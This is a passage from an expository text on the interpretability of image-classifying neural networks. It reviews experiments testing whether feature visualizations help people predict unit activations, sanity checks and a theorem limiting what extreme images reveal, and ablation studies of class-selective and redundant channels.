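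With feature visualizations, this small change brought scores close to chance. Scores with photographs also dropped sharply, and fell further when the test photographs came from the 95th and 85th percentiles. The researchers didn't try feature visualizations at those percentiles. The units that people found easiest at the extremes did not reliably stay easy.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder task was unfair. A unit might respond to one thing at the very top of its range and to something else below, in which case references from the top would prepare people poorly for the test. They thought this unlikely because, in a sample of units, the activations formed a single peak with a smooth tail rather than separate peaks.

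A smooth tail doesn't rule out superposition. In the two-channel example of superposition, the first channel's top photographs show only cats, although it also responds to dogs. If both responses vary enough from one photograph to the next, the two humps merge into one, and many photographs a little below the top show dogs. Superposition could therefore produce the drop in scores even if the references accurately show what activates the channel most. Someone using the images to understand the network would still mispredict much of what the channel does.

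### Replacing the participants with a program

The nine-network study cost about $12,000, nearly all of it paid to participants. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the same task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. Their program uses DreamSim, a measure of how alike two images look, tuned to match human judgements.

Let E⁺ be the strongly activating references and E⁻ the weakly activating ones, and let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a test photograph q and a set of references. For each test photograph, the program computes

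Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

It then estimates the probability of choosing correctly between the strongly activating photograph q⁺ and the weakly activating one q⁻ as

p = σ(α · (Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)))

The function σ converts any number to a probability and gives 0.5 for zero. The constant α, which the researchers fitted to a small sample of human scores, controls how quickly p moves away from 0.5 as the difference in similarity grows. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

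Here is an example with invented similarities.

| Test photograph | Similarity to strong references | Similarity to weak references | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| q⁺ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| q⁻ | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 |

The difference between the two values of Δ is 0.40. If α is 5, then p is σ(2), or 0.88.

Across individual units, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores, and noise in the human scores would have limited even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The researchers also tested the score's predictions on new units. In each of two networks, InceptionV1 and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units that the program rated easiest and the 42 that it rated hardest, then recruited 236 people to do the task. People did best on the units rated easiest and worst on those rated hardest, with randomly chosen units in between.

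The program only checks which images look alike, without forming a hypothesis about what a unit detects. If that is enough to predict human scores, people may be doing much the same. A high score would then mean that the photographs at the top of a unit's range resemble one another and differ from those at the bottom, but not that anyone knows which of their shared properties the unit responds to. Such matching would also favour photographs over optimized images as references, since the test images are photographs.

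Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as references. Each network's average score fell between about 0.80 and 0.91, and InceptionV1 had the highest. The easiest units were about equally easy in every network. The networks differed mostly in their hardest units, some of which scored barely above chance. More accurate networks tended to score lower (the correlation was between −0.5 and −0.6).

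Wider layers tended to score higher, as expected under superposition, but other differences between the layers could also explain this. However, in a small exploratory comparison, there was no systematic difference between a network's own units and the features of sparse autoencoders.

They also followed a ResNet-50 through training. Its score was above chance before training, apparently because the top photographs for many untrained units shared a colour. It rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognize.

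### Scoring without useful references

In 2026, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* identified a flaw in the task that Borowski and colleagues introduced. Participants can answer by elimination, without knowing what the unit detects. If the weakly activating references all show corn, and one of the two test photographs also shows corn, the other photograph must be the right answer.

To measure how much this helps, Colin's group kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs that ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 by how strongly they activated the unit. These photographs carry almost no information about what the unit detects, so people who relied on them would score 50%. The table compares the results with the original scores from the nine-network study.

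| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32, a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the control experiment | 2,480 | 1,840 |
| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Gain over uninformative references | 23 points | about 26 points |
| Share of the possible gain | 58% | 57% |

Both control scores were significantly above chance. The automated score is open to the same shortcut. If the strong references in the worked example were equally similar to both test photographs, they would cancel out, but the weak references would still leave a difference of 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15, which gives a p of 0.68.

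Colin's group concludes that the ranking of the two networks reverses because ViT-B/32 gains more over its own baseline, but this depends on how one corrects for the baseline. A network with a baseline of 60% has 40 points left to gain, while one with a baseline of 53.6% has 46.4. As a share of the possible gain, shown in the last row, the two networks are nearly equal. The control experiment therefore undermines the claim that ResNet-50 is easier to interpret, but it doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is.

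The correction matters most for comparisons between networks. The two baselines differ by more than six points, twice the gap between the original scores, and the other seven networks in the 2023 study have no measured baseline. InceptionV1 might owe part of its good score to easy eliminations. The finding that larger networks are no easier to interpret is also less certain, because differences in baseline could hide a real trend or create a false one. The same problem affects the ranking of 835 networks and the link it shows between accuracy and low scores.

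Comparisons between feature visualizations and photographs are safer, because they involve the same units in the same network. Photographs could still have an advantage if participants eliminated candidates that resembled the weakly activating references. When the strong references were feature visualizations, the weak ones were optimized images too, and a photograph of corn rules out another photograph of corn more obviously than an optimized image would. Three of Borowski's participants said the weak references had been important to their decisions. But in her second experiment, photographs still led in trials without weak references, by 73% to 65% when there was a single image. Elimination may therefore have widened the gap, but it can't account for all of it.

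This shortcut leaves two other findings largely unaffected. The test of the causal claim used no weakly activating references, and its baseline was a group that saw no references at all. The shortcut also can't explain the near-chance scores on less extreme photographs, because it inflates scores.

Whether elimination is cheating is also debatable. Someone who knows what pushes a channel lowest does know something about the channel. However, the ReLU sets every negative value to zero, so someone who can recognize the most negative photographs may still know little about what the channel passes on to the next layer.

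### Where a feature appears and what it is

Colin's group replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants could not answer by eliminating options. The group used these tasks to study six vision transformers, testing features from sparse autoencoders instead of the networks' own units. For each feature, participants saw an optimized image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heat maps showing where in those photographs it was active.

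In the first task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to appear. The researchers scored the click against a heat map of that photograph, which they made by hiding random parts of it and recording the effect on the feature. Let p be the share of pixels that are cooler than the one clicked, and m the share that are cooler than the average heat. The score is

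0.5 · p/m if p is less than m, and 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

A click on a spot of average heat scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest spot scores 1. If m = 0.7, a click with p = 0.85 scores 0.75.

The researchers chose this formula to put every feature on the same scale, with chance at 0.5, but the chance score actually varies between features. Someone who clicks at random averages 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.5 only if half the pixels are cooler than average. If m is 0.7, random clicks average 0.4. A feature confined to a small, hot area has a high m, so scores on such features are slightly too low.

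In the second task, participants described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. CLIP measured each description's plausibility, meaning how well it matched the active regions of the nine photographs. Another program measured how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed. The two tasks together produced about 13,400 usable answers from 377 people.

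| Network | Location score, out of 100 | Plausibility (chance is 0.19) | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

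The last four are foundation models, general-purpose networks that other systems build on. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions. All four did worse on location, plausibility and agreement than ViT-B, which is about the same size. Confidence was again a poor guide, since people felt surest about the features of DINOv2, which came last on location and agreement.

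Colin's group repeated the scoring with six other programs and got similar results, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.94. This reduces the concern that using CLIP to judge descriptions of CLIP's own features is circular.

None of the three measures correlated significantly with how well the networks classified or segmented images. This supports the earlier conclusion that more capable networks don't have more readable features, and it does so without the flaw in the earlier method. But six networks are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

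Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas scored higher on both tasks, with a correlation of 0.91 for location. This seems to conflict with a 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, which found no clear link between a unit's score and the local contrast in its activations, but the two studies measured different things. The 2023 study compared individual units within each network, and its task did not test location. The later study compared averages for six networks, so a single unusual network could have had a large effect on the correlation.

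The new tasks haven't yet been used to compare optimized images with photographs. Participants saw both together, along with the heat maps, so a high score doesn't show which of them helped. Running the location task on InceptionV1's channels, with a separate group of people for each kind of reference, would show whether photographs still help more than optimized images when participants don't have to choose between two test images.

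## Do the images show how the network handles ordinary photographs?

The prediction experiments measure what people learn from an optimized image. Researchers can also test the network directly by comparing its internal activations on an optimized image with those on a photograph. An image optimized for "cat" gets a high cat score, but it may activate different channels in the earlier layers than photographs of cats do. If so, it is a poor guide to how the network recognizes real cats.

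### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a sanity check on this idea and ran it on InceptionV1. They used output units, one for each class, because the correct label for an output unit is already known. In each layer, they compared the activations from three kinds of pairs:

- two photographs of the same class
- two photographs of different classes
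- a photograph of a class and an image optimized for that class with the 2017 method

They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation. For each image, it ranks the layer's n neurons by activation. If d is the difference between a neuron's two ranks, the correlation is

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Here is an invented example with five neurons.

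| Image | Activations | Correlation with the first cat |
|---|---|---|
| First photograph of a cat | 9, 5, 3, 1, 0 | |
| Second photograph of a cat | 8, 2, 4, 1, 0 | 0.9 |
| Photograph of an airplane | 2, 9, 0, 5, 1 | 0.3 |
| Image optimized for "cat" | 90, 10, 60, 50, 20 | 0.4 |

The optimized image produces much larger activations, but the comparison uses only their order. Geirhos and colleagues then rescaled the result so that 1 means "as similar as two photographs of the same class" and 0 means "as similar as two photographs of different classes". In the example, the optimized image scores (0.4 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.17.

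Comparing all the ImageNet validation photographs would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers picked 10 classes at random, made 10 optimized images for each, and compared a sample of the possible pairs.

The score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, then rose. In much of the network, an image optimized for "cat" was therefore no more similar to photographs of cats than a photograph of an airplane or a pizza was. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

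They accept that a good image might differ from photographs in its edges and colours, so a mismatch in the earliest layers would not worry them. They are more concerned about the middle layers, where channels respond to parts of objects. If an image shows which features the network uses to recognise a cat, it should activate the same paw and ear channels as photographs of cats do.

The rise in later layers is weak evidence that the network processes the two kinds of image alike. The optimizer raised the score of one class, and the last layers are closest to that score, so some agreement there is almost guaranteed.

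The result limits what a researcher can conclude from a class image. For example, the arm in the images for "dumbbell" shows that an arm can raise the dumbbell score, but not that the network relies on its arm-detecting channels to classify photographs of dumbbells.

### What a score near zero leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues tested output units, but most images in research on channels show hidden channels. A channel in mixed3b has far fewer layers beneath it than an output unit, so there are fewer unusual routes by which an optimized image could activate it. Researchers could extend the check to hidden channels by replacing the photographs of a class with the photographs that most activate the channel.

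The check also compares neurons position by position, so it is sensitive to where things appear. Suppose the filter −1, 0, 1 runs over two strips of eight pixels, one turning from dark to bright near the left end and the other near the right end. The channel's activations are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 for the first strip and 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 for the second. Both strips contain the same feature, and the channel's average is 0.33 for each, but the correlation between the two sets of activations is −0.5. Photographs of a class often have a similar layout, with the subject near the middle. An optimized image with cat parts scattered across the frame lacks that layout. Averaging each channel over its positions before comparing images would show how much layout affects the result.

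Another harmless cause could be that photographs share properties that optimized images lack, such as smooth areas and natural colours. The numbers below are invented.

| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two photographs of cats | 0.40 |
| Photographs of a cat and an airplane | 0.30 |
| Photograph of a cat, image optimized for "cat" | 0.30 |
| Photograph of a cat, image optimized for "airplane" | 0.20 |

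The image optimized for "cat" scores 0 on the rescaled measure, but it is 0.10 closer to the cat photograph than the image optimized for "airplane" is. The two pairs of photographs also differ by 0.10. The "cat" image therefore contains information about cats, which the score doesn't reflect because the image is unlike a photograph in other ways. The check's three comparisons don't include a photograph paired with an image optimized for a different class, so the last row of the table adds that control.

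Geirhos and colleagues tested whether an unfamiliar kind of image could explain the failure. They recalculated the two reference values with photographs from NINCO, which contains none of ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same NINCO class were still much more similar to each other than optimized images were to ImageNet photographs. This rules out unfamiliar subject matter as the cause. But both reference values compare photographs with other photographs, so they don't show how much similarity is lost when one image isn't a photograph. Comparing photographs with drawings of the same class would be a better test. If drawings also scored near 0, a low score would not mean that an image is a bad picture of its class.

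The check can also favour the wrong image. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If a unit responds only to the grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check, although it doesn't show which part the unit responds to. A picture of grass alone would explain the unit better, but it would probably match the photographs less well because it has no cow. Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method. The grass example suggests that it isn't necessary either, since an accurate image can score lower for leaving out things that don't matter to the unit.

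### Does the check work for newer methods?

*Feature Accentuation* used a version of the check on InceptionV1, with 50 classes and Pearson correlation, which compares the activations themselves instead of their ranks. Conventional visualizations did poorly again. The paper's own method starts from a photograph x₀ and maximizes

A(x) − λ‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖

where A(x) is the target's activation and a(x) lists the activations in an early layer, mixed3a. The penalty keeps the new image close to the photograph in that layer.

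With a moderate λ, these images matched photographs of their class better, on average, than the photographs matched one another. The comparison left out each image's own starting photograph. With λ set to 0, the images became more like ordinary feature visualizations. With a large λ, they matched photographs very well in early layers but less well in later ones.

An artificial image can resemble photographs more than they resemble each other, just as an average of the photographs can. Suppose half of the variation in each photograph's activations is typical of the class and the other half is peculiar to that photograph. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5. An image with only the typical half has a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with each of them. An artificial image that exaggerates what is typical of the class could have a similar effect.

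Some of this success comes from the method itself, because each image begins as a photograph of the right class and the penalty keeps it close to that photograph in one of the layers that the check measures. The paper acknowledges that the penalty may also keep a misleading cue out of an image if showing it clearly would require a large change to the photograph.

The paper also tested whether people could use the images to predict which of two similar crops from photographs would activate a channel in mixed4e. About 300 people took part, and the test covered 50 channels. Participants were right 50% of the time with no explanation, 56% with the photograph that most activated the channel, and 58% with an accentuated image. The trials were deliberately difficult because each used a photograph that activated the channel strongly but was represented differently in the network from the channel's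 top photograph. The experiment did not include conventional visualizations, so it can't show whether doing well on the sanity check makes an image more useful.

The same paper also tested the method after replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, a few layers at a time. With the trained weights, the method produced images of four bird classes from a photograph of a junco, a small songbird. As more layers became random, it first made unrelated changes to the photograph and then hardly changed it. These images therefore depend on what the network has learned, although the test used only one photograph.

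Geirhos and colleagues recommend running their check on every new visualization method, but other measures are still common. Görgün and colleagues match activations in intermediate layers directly, so their images might do well on the check, but they mainly evaluate them with classification, realism scores and human ratings. Their closest equivalent to the check is a two-dimensional map of activations in a ResNet50's last hidden layer for photographs and optimized images of five dog breeds. Images from Fourier-based methods collapsed to one point, far from every photograph, while their own images fell in the middle of the correct groups. DeepInversion's images also fell in the correct groups, although people would have trouble recognizing a dog in them, so an image can produce the right activations in a late layer and still be hard to interpret.

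Zhou and colleagues judge a set of images by how strongly they activate a feature and how close they are to natural images. Neither standard directly measures what happens in the layers before the feature. An image could do well on both and still activate the feature through unusual activity in those layers, although this seems less likely for a realistic image.

### What the highest and lowest points leave unknown

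Better optimization might produce images that pass the check, but it would not remove another limit, which Geirhos and colleagues proved mathematically. They treat a unit as a function f that maps every possible image to an activation between 0 and 1. Perfect feature visualization would supply the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activation values. A person or program then uses this information to predict f for other images.

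A guess halfway between the lowest and highest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. They proved that no other way of using the four facts can guarantee a smaller error if all we know about f is that a neural network computes it. The same is true if we know that f is monotone, meaning that it never switches between rising and falling.

Two functions of a single number x between 0 and 1 show why.

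| x | x⁸ | 1 − (1 − x)⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.00002 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.996 |
| 0.75 | 0.100 | 0.99998 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions increase throughout, from a minimum of 0 at x = 0 to a maximum of 1 at x = 1. But at x = 0.5, one is almost at its minimum and the other almost at its maximum. Someone who knew only what the functions have in common couldn't tell whether the activation at that point is closer to the top or the bottom of the range, and any guess would be off by at least 0.496 for one of them.

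The proof uses even simpler functions on the same interval, ReLU(2x − 1) and 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x), which equal 0 and 1 at x = 0.5. Each needs only one ReLU, so the problem doesn't depend on complicated functions that no network would learn.

Convex functions, which never curve downward, are slightly easier to predict. If such a function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, it can't go above the straight line between those points. It could be the line itself, which gives 0.5 at the midpoint, or ReLU(2x − 1), which gives 0. A guess of 0.25 is off by a quarter of the full range in both cases, and the theorem shows that no method can guarantee a smaller error. At x = 0.7 the two functions give 0.7 and 0.4, so we can't even be sure whether the value is closer to 0 or to 1.

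Exact prediction is guaranteed in only two of the cases studied: a constant function, and a straight-line function of a single input, because two points determine a line. A known limit on the function's slope sometimes helps. If f goes from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and its slope can't exceed 1, it must be the straight line. If the slope can be as high as 2, both ReLU functions are possible again.

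Even a straight-line function of two inputs can be ambiguous. The functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both reach 0 at (0, 1) and 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regularizer could resolve this case. Similarly, if the image's overall magnitude is fixed, the best image for a first-layer filter reveals the filter's weights. Deeper channels aren't straight-line functions of the pixels, so this solution doesn't extend to them.

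### How much does a worst-case theorem matter?

One reply is that the theorem concerns the worst function that could fit the facts, whereas researchers study the functions that training produces. Geirhos and colleagues accept that they don't know how often training produces functions like their counterexamples, and call this an open problem. They also see no conflict with the experiments in which people predicted activations better than chance. A person's way of reading an image may work for many real channels, but the person can't tell which ones from the image alone.

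The reply is sound but incomplete. The theorem rules out a guarantee of success, but people may still succeed in practice, and only experiments can measure how often they do. Those experiments give some reason for concern because people's scores fell close to chance when the test photographs were slightly less extreme.

Optimized images also activate a channel far beyond its normal range. Borowski and colleagues found that they almost always produced activations about ten times as large as those from natural images. If the optimized image sets the top of the scale at 1, photographs fall at roughly 0.1 or below. This makes it easy to predict that a photograph will be closer to the minimum than to the maximum, but doesn't help predict which photographs activate the channel more than others. Stopping the optimization early, at about the activation a photograph produces, gave images that had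 less colour contrast, looked no more like photographs, and showed hardly any meaningful features.

Another reply is that researchers can check a channel over its whole range of activations instead of relying on the extremes, as Olah's group did for a curve detector. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because photographs at intermediate activations provide the information that the two extremes leave out.

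If a label correctly predicts the channel's response to 95 of 100 photographs chosen at random, its accuracy on photographs from the same source is probably between about 89% and 98%, however the channel responds to other kinds of image. This kind of check doesn't guarantee correct predictions for every possible image, but a researcher who cares about photographs doesn't need that guarantee.

The photographs must cover the channel's range of activations, however. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their argument also applies to a channel's top five or ten dataset examples, because two functions can have the same top examples and differ on other images. Choosing every photograph with an activation above some threshold only partly solves the problem. Zhou and colleagues show that when high activations are rare, most of the chosen images lie just above the threshold, so a small change in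 the threshold can change much of the selection.

The theory also suggests that units closer to linear functions should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1, starting from photographs that strongly activated each unit and optimizing them further. They measured how much the gradient turned between steps, because the gradient of a linear function always points the same way. Units whose gradients turned less at the start were easier for people to interpret (the correlation between turning and interpretability was −0.36). But a second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, had no relationship with interpretability. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary.

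### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it. Explainable Intelligent Systems gave similar advice because researchers had tuned the methods by eye. The sanity check and the theorem add reasons that would still apply without such tuning.

In exploratory work, an image only has to suggest an idea worth testing, as the pictures of the high-low frequency detectors did. If the idea is wrong, researchers lose some time, but a later test can expose the mistake.

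Confirming the idea requires evidence that could show it to be wrong. New photographs, drawings and the channel's weights can all provide such evidence, as they did for the curve detectors. More optimized images of the same channel are a weaker test because they share the limits of the first ones.

Independent evidence is especially important when the person examining a network didn't build it. The maker of a network can alter its feature visualizations while barely changing how it behaves on photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues advise outside auditors, such as regulators, not to rely on these images.

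## Does the network depend on the channels that people can interpret?

An accurate picture of a channel doesn't show what the network does with the channel's output. Feature visualization runs the image forward only as far as the chosen layer, so replacing all the later layers wouldn't change the picture. If the next layer multiplied the output of a channel that responds to wheels by zero, the optimizer would still produce a picture of wheels, even though the channel would have no effect on any classification.

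Researchers test whether a network uses a channel by switching the channel off and measuring how much worse the network performs. They call this ablation, or lesioning in papers that borrow from neuroscience. It normally means setting the channel to zero at every position, without retraining the rest of the network.

### Class selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether specialized channels matter more than others. They measured specialization with an index adapted from neuroscience. For each class, they averaged a channel's activation over all positions and all images of the class. If μₘₐₓ is the highest of these averages and μ₋ₘₐₓ is the mean over the other classes, then

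selectivity = (μₘₐₓ − μ₋ₘₐₓ) / (μₘₐₓ + μ₋ₘₐₓ)

The index is 1 for a channel that responds to only one class and 0 for a channel that responds equally to all of them. Here are three invented channels in a network with ten classes.

| Channel | Average activation | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 9 for cats, 1 for each other class | 0.8 |
| Wheels | 8 for cars, buses, trucks and bicycles, 0 for the other six | 0.5 |
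| Curves | 3 for every class | 0 |

All three could have equally clear pictures. Class selectivity is therefore a poor measure of interpretability, particularly in early layers, where channels detect things that occur in every class.

### Selective channels and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues removed channels one at a time from an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They did the same with the units of a small non-convolutional network for handwritten digits. After each removal they recorded how much the network's error on new images rose.

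In the digit network, selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

Selectivity rose with depth, while removals did more damage in early layers, so mixing layers could by itself produce a negative correlation between selectivity and damage. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation within each layer, the early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship, and the later layers showed none.

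They also found that networks that generalize well depend less on individual channels. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorize, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels as the researchers removed more channels. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images withstood removals better than the five that did worst. Batch normalization made networks more robust to removals and also made their channels less selective.

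Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying them through activation maximization "may be misleading". Their evidence doesn't fully support this warning. They acknowledge that they measured selectivity for classes and not for features, so we can't tell from their result whether a network depends on its wheel or curve channels.

### One class at a time

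*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* repeated the removals but also recorded the loss of accuracy for each class. In an AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, one channel in the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half of the channels in that layer, when removed, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

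Removing a channel can lower accuracy on the classes that depend on it but barely change overall accuracy, because the average includes hundreds of classes that don't depend on it.

| Channel removed | Loss in the worst-hit class | Loss in each other class | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 50 points | 0 | 0.5 points |
| Unselective | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |

Removing the unselective channel lowers overall accuracy twice as much as removing the selective one, but it doesn't lower accuracy much in any single class. Real channels followed the same pattern. Removing the more selective ones reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but reduced accuracy more in the class that suffered most. The two papers are therefore compatible. The loss in the bedroom class is the more relevant measure for someone who wants to know why a network labelled a photograph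 "bedroom".

However, with 365 classes, the largest loss will be well above the average for almost any kind of damage. The researchers therefore rotated the layer, as in the earlier test of Network Dissection's labels, and removed random directions instead of channels. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing channels did, so the large losses are at least partly specific to channels.

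They also trained a simple classifier to predict which class would be harmed most, using scores for how well each channel matched various labelled concepts. After training on channels from three networks, it picked the right class for 38.7% of the channels in two others, compared with about 0.3% for guessing among 365 classes. This is better evidence than a few striking examples, although most predictions were still wrong. Class selectivity predicted almost as well, at 38.1%.

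Removing several channels had a larger effect. When the researchers chose channels to hurt a class as much as possible, the class lost about 28 points on average after they removed five channels and more than 40 after they removed ten. Removing the same number at random had a negligible effect.

### Four channels for ski resorts

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier they trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they used training images to rank the layer's 512 channels by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to tell that class from the rest. They measured the final effects on other images.

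| Channels removed | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance is 50%) | All 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important channels detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The other classes followed the same pattern. Removing a class's 20 most important channels lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%.

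Classes share these channels. The top-20 lists for the 365 classes have 7,300 entries in total, drawn from 512 channels, so the average channel is in the top 20 for about 14 classes. Bau and colleagues also found that channels important to many classes matched labelled concepts better than channels important to one class or none. A tree channel, for example, helps to identify many scenes, which makes it useful and easy to label but not very selective for any one class. This may partly explain why class selectivity predicts overall importance so badly.

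The channels were chosen by the damage they caused, and their labels were examined afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that the most important channels for a class often have sensible labels. It is weaker evidence that a channel with a sensible label is important.

Their experiments on image generators test the labels more directly, because the generated picture shows the effect of removing channels. In a network that generates pictures of churches, removing 20 tree channels eliminated more than half of the tree area. Other objects stayed intact, and the network drew the parts of the buildings that the trees had covered.

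### Training without selective channels

Ablation can't tell us whether a network had to learn selective channels in the first place. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, added the selectivity index to the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = classification error − α · (average selectivity)

A negative α penalizes selective channels, and a positive α rewards them.

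| Network | Change in selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet | Reduced | Rose by over 2% |
| ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 | Reduced 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 20-fold, nearly to zero | Fell by about 2% |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

A network might have kept its selectivity despite the penalty by moving it from single channels to mixtures of channels. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by estimating the highest selectivity that any linear mixture could have. Their results suggest that the penalty suppressed selectivity in general, not only in single channels.

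This is strong evidence that a network can classify well without class-selective channels. But the penalized networks learned a different solution, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective channels. The penalty also allows interpretable features that many classes share, such as the wheel and curve channels above.

Selective channels might also help a network learn, even if the finished network could work without them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) points out that Leavitt and Morcos didn't examine how the importance of selectivity changes during training, apart from one set of controls. It also describes their follow-up, which found that increasing selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial changes, while reducing it made them more robust to naturally occurring ones. So whether selectivity is harmful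 depends partly on the images the network is given.

### Selective and strongly active

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested whether a unit's selectivity matters in combination with how active it is. For each class, they split the units in every layer into four equal bands by how much more the units responded to that class than to others, then split each band into four equal groups by average activation. They removed one of the resulting 16 groups at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

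In AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, removing the group of units that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. Removing it from one layer of AlexNet pushed "bookcase" down nearly 300 places in the ranking of 1,000 classes. "Junco" never fell more than 60 places. Removing groups that were selective but less active often had little effect, so an average over all selective units would mix large effects with small ones. Hayne and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier studies found a weak link between selectivity and importance.

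They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the class from a group's activations alone. The probes worked well on selective groups, including groups that responded more to other classes than to the target, yet removing some of these groups hardly affected the network. A group can therefore contain enough information to identify a class without the network using that information to do so.

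The method may explain part of the role of activity, because setting a unit to zero changes the next layer's input more if the unit was strongly active. Active units therefore tend to look more important in any such test. The pattern was also less clear in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, where several other groups mattered.

### Backup channels

Removing one channel can do less damage than its role would suggest, because another channel may do the same job. Suppose channels A and B both detect wheels, and the car score is their sum, capped at 1. If both have an activation of 1 on a photograph of a car, removing either one leaves the score at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0.

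| Removed | Car score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |

If two channels store the same feature, someone who removed them one at a time could conclude that the network uses neither. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that real networks store some features redundantly in several units. Removing channels in groups helps to account for this redundancy, and it can change the result. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), one team confirmed the findings of Morcos and colleagues for single units, but when it removed several units at once, the results suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

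Besides having this kind of redundancy beforehand, a network can adjust after the removal. Hu and colleagues cite work on language models in which later components partly made up for the removed parts, by an amount that varied between inputs.

A network can compensate for lost channels much better if it is retrained. In *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, Miao and Dobs (2025) studied a VGG16 that recognized both faces and objects. They removed the 20% of channels in its last convolutional layer that mattered most for recognizing faces, and face accuracy fell from 92.5% to 30.5%. When they retrained the network with those channels permanently off, it fully recovered.

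The original network used its face channels, since removing them was so damaging, but the task didn't require those particular channels. The same distinction best reconciles the work of Leavitt and Morcos, who tested what a network could do after different training, with that of Bau and colleagues, who tested what a finished network does. Miao and Dobs didn't identify which channels took over, so the recovered network may rely on new face channels or on a more distributed solution.

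### Activations that no photograph produces

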